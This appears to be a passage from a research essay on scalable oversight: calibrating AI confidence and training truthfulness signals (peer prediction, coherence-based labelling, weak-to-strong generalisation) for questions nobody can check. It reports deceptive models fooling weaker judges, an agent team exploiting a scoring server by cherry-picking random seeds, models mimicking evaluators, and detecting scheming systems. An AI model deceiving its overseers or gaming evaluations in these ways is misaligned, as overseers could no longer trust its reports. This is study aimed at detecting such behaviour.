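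Reviewers can check some features of a credence without knowing the fact. They can see whether the probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to 1 (or less, if the question may have no answer), and whether those probabilities change when they remove an important experiment from the evidence. These checks catch careless reports, but an evaluation simulator could pass them.

For a large safety assessment, the credence may even be harder to check than the fact. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.98 that the next system is not scheming, the developers deploy it, and it turns out to be scheming, with terrible consequences. The developers now know the fact, but they still don't know whether 0.98 was unreasonable, since events with a probability of 0.02 sometimes happen.

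### Does calibration carry over to harder questions?

Developers might train a model to be calibrated on questions they can check, then rely on it for questions they can't. Recent experiments test part of this idea. They usually measure *calibration error* by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 0.2 means that confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average.

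Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs to read. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from some questions so that the model would sometimes have good reason for doubt. Adding the Brier score to the right-or-wrong reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy (62.1 per cent, against 63.0 without it). Asking the model to discuss its uncertainty, without changing the reward, only reduced the error to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

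The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions covering trivia, science, maths and common sense. Calibration error on these was 0.21 with the new reward, compared with 0.46 with right-or-wrong reward and 0.40 before either kind of training. Damani and colleagues found that the model could still place high confidence in several contradictory answers.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems alone. On 100 very difficult competition problems, its calibration error was 0.18, against 0.56 for the same model trained with right-or-wrong reward. On obscure factual questions, the error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and they concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. That conclusion overstates the result. The model answered only 6 per cent of these questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 must come almost entirely from overconfidence.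 It did become better at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones, which is useful even when its confidence is far too high overall.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the reward that Damani and colleagues devised, then compared its results on easier and harder sets of maths problems. Accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower, so the model had not learned to lower its confidence enough on harder problems.

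They attribute this to models' initial habit of stating a few high numbers. Before this training, fewer than 5 per cent of responses from the three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the responses a model produces, so a model that almost never states a confidence of 0.2 gets almost no chance to learn when it should. Wang and colleagues therefore added a preparatory stage. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set the confidence for each answer by averaging the share of the 50 that were correct with 1 if that answer was correct or 0 if it was wrong. They then trained the model on examples spread evenly across the range of confidence.

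| Training | Error on the kind of question used in training | Error on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, with the Brier score added | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Wang and colleagues, the same combined reward | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Wang and colleagues, after the preparatory stage | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Other results are mixed. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training on maths improved calibration on science and trivia questions, though calibration on unfamiliar material remained difficult. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) examines rules for converting a model's raw confidence into a better estimate. Rules fitted to school maths problems improved the estimates on a harder version of those problems, but rules fitted to the harder version generally made the estimates worse on the easier one. In *Future Confidence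 Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), signs of confidence inside a model carried over between similar sets of questions but not reliably between factual recall, logic and maths. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) concludes that correct calibration requires examples as difficult as the questions a model will face.

That conclusion is discouraging, since developers have no such examples for uncheckable questions. Every experiment here also tested the model on questions with known answers, because researchers can't compute a calibration error without them. The results show that calibration often improves on unfamiliar questions but remains poor on many. They don't show whether the improvement extends to questions nobody can check. People may not be a better guide, since *Confidence Calibration in Large Language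 Models* (2026) notes that human overconfidence also grows with difficulty. Part of this effect may be a statistical artefact.

### A rival to truth, or a way of pursuing it?

Credence looks like a rival target to truth because a model can meet one standard and fail the other. A model that reports 0.7 for a statement that turns out to be false may have used its evidence perfectly. A second model that declares the same statement certainly false on a hunch is right, but more confident than its evidence supports. A developer should prefer the first model, because hunches will not keep succeeding. A model can also report a well-supported credence when it cannot find out the truth, such as 0.5 for the statement that the number of dinosaurs was odd.

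On the other hand, a credence is always a credence that something is true. Someone who gives a probability of 0.7 that Socrates sneezed has an opinion about Socrates, not about what an evaluator would say. The Brier score also measures distance from the fact, and a model gets the best possible score by reporting 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood. In the formula for the expected penalty, honest reporting eliminates (r − p)² but leaves p(1 − p), which shrinks only as the model becomes more certain. To become more certain and stay calibrated, the model has to find better evidence or make better use of the evidence it has. In the example of 100 statements, both models are calibrated, but the one that always reports 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21, while the one that separates more likely from less likely statements has 0.17.

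This seems the stronger argument. A model with incomplete evidence pursues the truth by reporting what its evidence supports and by improving that evidence where it can. But the probability supported by the evaluator's evidence competes with truth as a training target, because a reporter could match it exactly while concealing a theft. An anti-realist who doubts that there is a fact about the sneeze will also doubt that there is anything for a credence of 0.7 to be about.

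## Training signals that need no answer key

A proper scoring rule needs the outcome, which nobody can supply for an uncheckable question. Researchers have therefore tried to compute rewards from other signals, such as how well answers predict one another, how well a model's own labels fit together, or what specialists can rule out. They have also trained models on easier questions, or on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the models will do well on harder questions. All these methods rely on something that usually accompanies truth, and they can fail when it doesn't.

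### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction began as a way to get honest answers from crowds of people when nobody could check what they reported. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. They start with a question, several models' answers to it, and a separate model called the expert, which can be much weaker than the others. The expert estimates how likely one model's answer (the target) is, first without seeing another model's answer (the source) and then after seeing it. The source earns:

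score = ln Pr(target answer | source answer) − ln Pr(target answer)

If the source raises the expert's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, it earns ln 0.8 − ln 0.4 = ln 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, it loses the same amount. Each answer serves as the source for every target, and its scores are averaged.

The idea is that knowledge helps predict ignorance more than the other way round. A student who solves a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, but a student who made one of those mistakes is little help in predicting the solution.

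Qiu and colleagues first state a known theorem, which assumes that all the models share a prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to the answers each might privately reach. Under this assumption, no model can expect a higher reward from lying if the others are honest, and no other stable set of strategies gives a higher reward. But an honest answer here is the one the model privately favours, which may be false. The theorem also doesn't imply that honesty gives a higher reward than every alternative. If all the models swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert knew this, their answers would predict one another exactly as well as before.

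Models trained on different data won't share a prior, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem that lets priors differ within limits, provided they come from the same population. With enough participants and experts, a model can then gain very little by lying. For example, if there are four possible answers and the two constants that limit the variation add up to 2, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts for 95 per cent confidence that lying gains at most 0.1. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so this theorem can't explain why it worked.

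In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the original Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy and worked better than training it on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama, so the experiment shows that the reward can undo the effects of deceptive training, but not that it can teach a model truths it would otherwise miss.

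When a deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the model judging it, the judge's scores were worse than random guessing at separating honest from deceptive answers. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold, and it resisted deception better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert able to solve the problem itself learns little from the source, while a weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms the weak expert's predictions more and lowers the source's reward more.

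A larger expert can reverse the result. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. The relationship also varied by subject. Average scores rose with accuracy across areas of mathematics (a correlation of 0.80), but there was almost no relationship in the humanities (0.02) and a negative one in general knowledge (−0.56).

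Peer prediction can also reward a deceptive majority. When at least two of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored them higher than the honest ones. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The same problem can arise without deception if most models have learned the same misconception from their training data, because an answer that repeats it will predict the others very well.

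### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use only one model's own judgements. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, takes a pretrained model, a set of unlabelled claims and a simple rule about which labels contradict each other. It searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest value of:

U = α × (sum of ln Pr(each label | its claim and all the other labelled claims)) − (number of contradictions)

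The first part is high when the model could guess each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow one concept. On its own, it would often be highest when everything is labelled true, since those labels are easy to guess. The second part prevents this by penalising contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same sum. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

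Suppose the four claims are that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The labels "false, true, false, true" contain no contradictions and follow a single concept. The reverse labels are also consistent, and they get a lower score only because the model already has a concept of what "harmless" means.

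The search starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labeled claims, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally if U falls. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. This table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on other labels |
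|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification: is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, or is it a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca: which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from human annotators) |

The method was also about 80 per cent accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, while human annotators were 60 per cent accurate. This is good evidence that a model's accuracy can exceed that of its evaluators. Wen, Ankner and colleagues then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

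The method finds only concepts that are already salient to the model. To show this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Mentioning the sun is not part of the model's idea of a good poem, and the method did no better than chance. This is a problem for uncheckable questions because the concept that fits the labels best could be "what educated people believe" rather than "what is true".

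In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods, such as feeding a model's first guesses back to it as examples, did nearly as well. Fine-tuning with a combination of these methods recovered 91 to 99 per cent of the improvement from correct labels. The share was lower with about 30,000 training examples than with about 2,000, because a model trained on correct labels kept improving. The researchers suggest that large training runs teach a model something new instead of just drawing out what it already knows.

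They also had trouble reproducing the original results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent during the search and then fell to about 46 per cent. Someone with the answer key could have stopped at the peak, but the method is meant for people who don't have one.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several related methods, though not Internal Coherence Maximization itself, on data where something else was more salient than truth. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Most methods also lost more than ten percentage points on maths problems when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

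They then mixed maths solutions with value claims typical of liberals or conservatives. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the value claims intermediate scores, but these methods were about equally confident in both.

### Asking specialists what the answer is not

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such judgements to measure a model's accuracy. They use multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, they pick a specialist at random and ask whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option.

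It would be too generous to count every answer that escapes a "no" as correct. With four options, a wrong answer is the one ruled out only a third of the time. Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be the share of these questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option. The model avoids that option whenever it is right, and also on (K − 2)/(K − 1) of the questions it gets wrong:

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

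Solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a model avoids the ruled-out option on 90 per cent of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

A "no" gives less information than a correct answer, so researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A of them to match the precision of one correct answer, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. This is nearly 4 for a model that gets 70 per cent of four-option questions right, but 71 for one that gets 20 per cent of sixteen-option questions right. Yin and colleagues' estimates were accurate on medical exam questions, where 300 rulings gave an average of 92.7 per cent, the same as the full answer key. The estimates varied widely on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries. The researchers also used such rulings to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents,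 and the agents it found outperformed standard designs.

Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from the answer key instead of asking real specialists, so the replies were never wrong. If specialists failed to recognise a fifth of the cases in their own field, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time on questions with four options would appear to be right only about 59 per cent of the time. And if one specialist claimed too many cases, a model could improve its score by giving answers from that specialist's field.

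The method is useful when a group collectively has enough knowledge to answer a question but no one person does. It adds nothing for a yes-or-no question, because ruling out "odd" establishes "even". It also doesn't help when no specialist can rule out any answer.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Another approach is to train a model on questions people can check and hope that it does well on the rest. Bowkis and colleagues consider this for "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which human judgement gets systematically wrong. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people do it well even though they can't say exactly how.

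Combining evidence about an AI system's safety is much harder. Suppose ten papers each suggest that the system isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless without it, ten more papers of the same kind won't remove that doubt. Reviewers who treat the papers as independent will be far too confident.

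Bowkis and colleagues call the task that developers care about the true task and the easier one the training proxy. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. For training on the proxy to work, three claims have to hold:

1. Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
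2. This is still so when the model moves from training to deployment.
3. The model's performance itself survives that move.

They are less worried about the move to deployment, partly because developers can keep training a model on deployment data. The first claim is harder to establish because testing it directly would require judging performance on the true task. If the existing honesty tests don't measure honesty, a model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments.

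Where researchers can check the answers to hard questions, results are mixed on how well training on easy questions prepares models for them. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) divided the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had answered them. They then trained each model on a single level. The gains were largest on neighbouring levels and shrank on more distant ones, until some models did worse than before training. This contradicts research from 2024, which found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data.

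The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy the answers it is given. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on easy planning problems and found that every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on hard ones, with reinforcement learning working best.

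Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people find hard are often not the ones models get wrong. Developers who train a model on questions that are easy by human standards may therefore misjudge how far it has to generalize to answer harder ones.

Training sometimes carries over to very different tasks. Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using only labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The classifier ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87 per cent of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67 per cent of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. A developer could not have known from the number statements which result to expect.

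### From a weak teacher to a strong student

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model labels examples and a larger model trains on the labels. The small model stands in for people supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. Ideally, the larger model infers the task from the labels and then uses its own knowledge instead of copying the small model's mistakes. If the mistakes follow a pattern, however, the larger model can learn the pattern and become an evaluation simulator.

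Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher scores 60 per cent and the student would score 80 per cent if trained on correct labels. If the student scores 65 per cent after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a much better result in April. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude agents working in parallel in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it within five days.

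One of the agents' ideas was to estimate how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of example and correct its labels accordingly. This method recovered 0.78. It resembles working back from a report of 0.81 to a credence of 0.7, except that the agents estimated the error rates from the data without knowing the correct answers. When the researchers tried the idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production system, the improvement was half a point, within the noise.

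The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send their predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels. The training methods they found therefore need no answer key, although the agents used the server's scores to find them. The agents also exploited the scoring, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the ones that scored best.

### Where the answer key came in

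The training signals for all these methods can be computed without the answers to the hard questions, but the researchers had those answers and used them to varying degrees.

| Method | How the experiments used known answers |
|---|---|
| Peer prediction | To measure accuracy; Qiu and colleagues also recommend using them to choose the expert |
| Internal Coherence Maximization | To measure accuracy; on TruthfulQA, perhaps also to define which labels were consistent |
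| Partitioned supervision | To generate the specialists' replies and check the estimates |
| Easy-to-hard generalisation | To label the easy questions and measure accuracy on the hard ones |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | To score the agents' attempts while they searched for a method |

According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for TruthfulQA grouped answers by whether they had the same correct label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and several of the possible answers are false. Grouping these answers in effect revealed to the model that they were either all true or all false. If the model recognised one as false, it got the others right without knowing anything about them.

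Testing a method on questions with known answers is good practice, and nobody could have discovered these failures otherwise. But applying the methods to questions nobody can check is then an extrapolation. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail silently there, for example when developers use it to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem is another reason for caution whenever the signal depends only on behaviour.

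### What could support the extrapolation

The most direct evidence would come from questions that are open today but become checkable later. Researchers could record a method's answers now and compare them with the facts once these are known. They would have to fix every choice in advance, including the size of the expert and when to stop the search, so that nobody could adjust the method to fit the facts.

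Bowkis and colleagues suggest a quicker version, which uses research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. More of these problems would be available for older models. This keeps the answers from the model but not from the researchers, who could still try several versions of a method and report the one that worked.

Such tests would be especially good at exposing overconfidence. A method that confidently called the dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* green in 2005 would have looked no worse than any other until palaeontologists worked out the animal's colour. But the questions that get settled tend to be the ones whose evidence survived, so we learn less from them about how well a method handles questions whose evidence is gone.

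For some of those questions, we can recognise a bad answer without knowing the right one. For example, 0.9 is too high a probability to assign to the number of dinosaurs having been odd. Researchers could include many questions like this in a test, but passing it would not show that a method can find the truth when evidence exists but people can't interpret it.

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing methods that non-experts supervise on questions that only experts can check, using the experts' answers. If a method remained accurate as the gap between the two groups widened, we would have some reason to trust it a little beyond what experts can check. The findings on peer prediction and deception show an encouraging trend, but Kordi and colleagues' results on difficulty show the opposite trend.

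Knowing why a method works would also help. If researchers could show that a model stores true and false claims differently, whether or not people can check them, they could expect a method that relies on this difference to work on uncheckable questions too. Without such an explanation, they can't judge from past successes alone how far to trust the method on other questions.

When an AI system might be scheming, developers can't wait for the outcome to find out. They could test a detection method on a small model that they have trained to pursue a hidden objective, because they would know what the method should find. They would then have to judge how far the result applies to a larger system that might have developed such an objective on its own. Bowkis and colleagues class this judgement as a fuzzy task, which people may get wrong without finding out.
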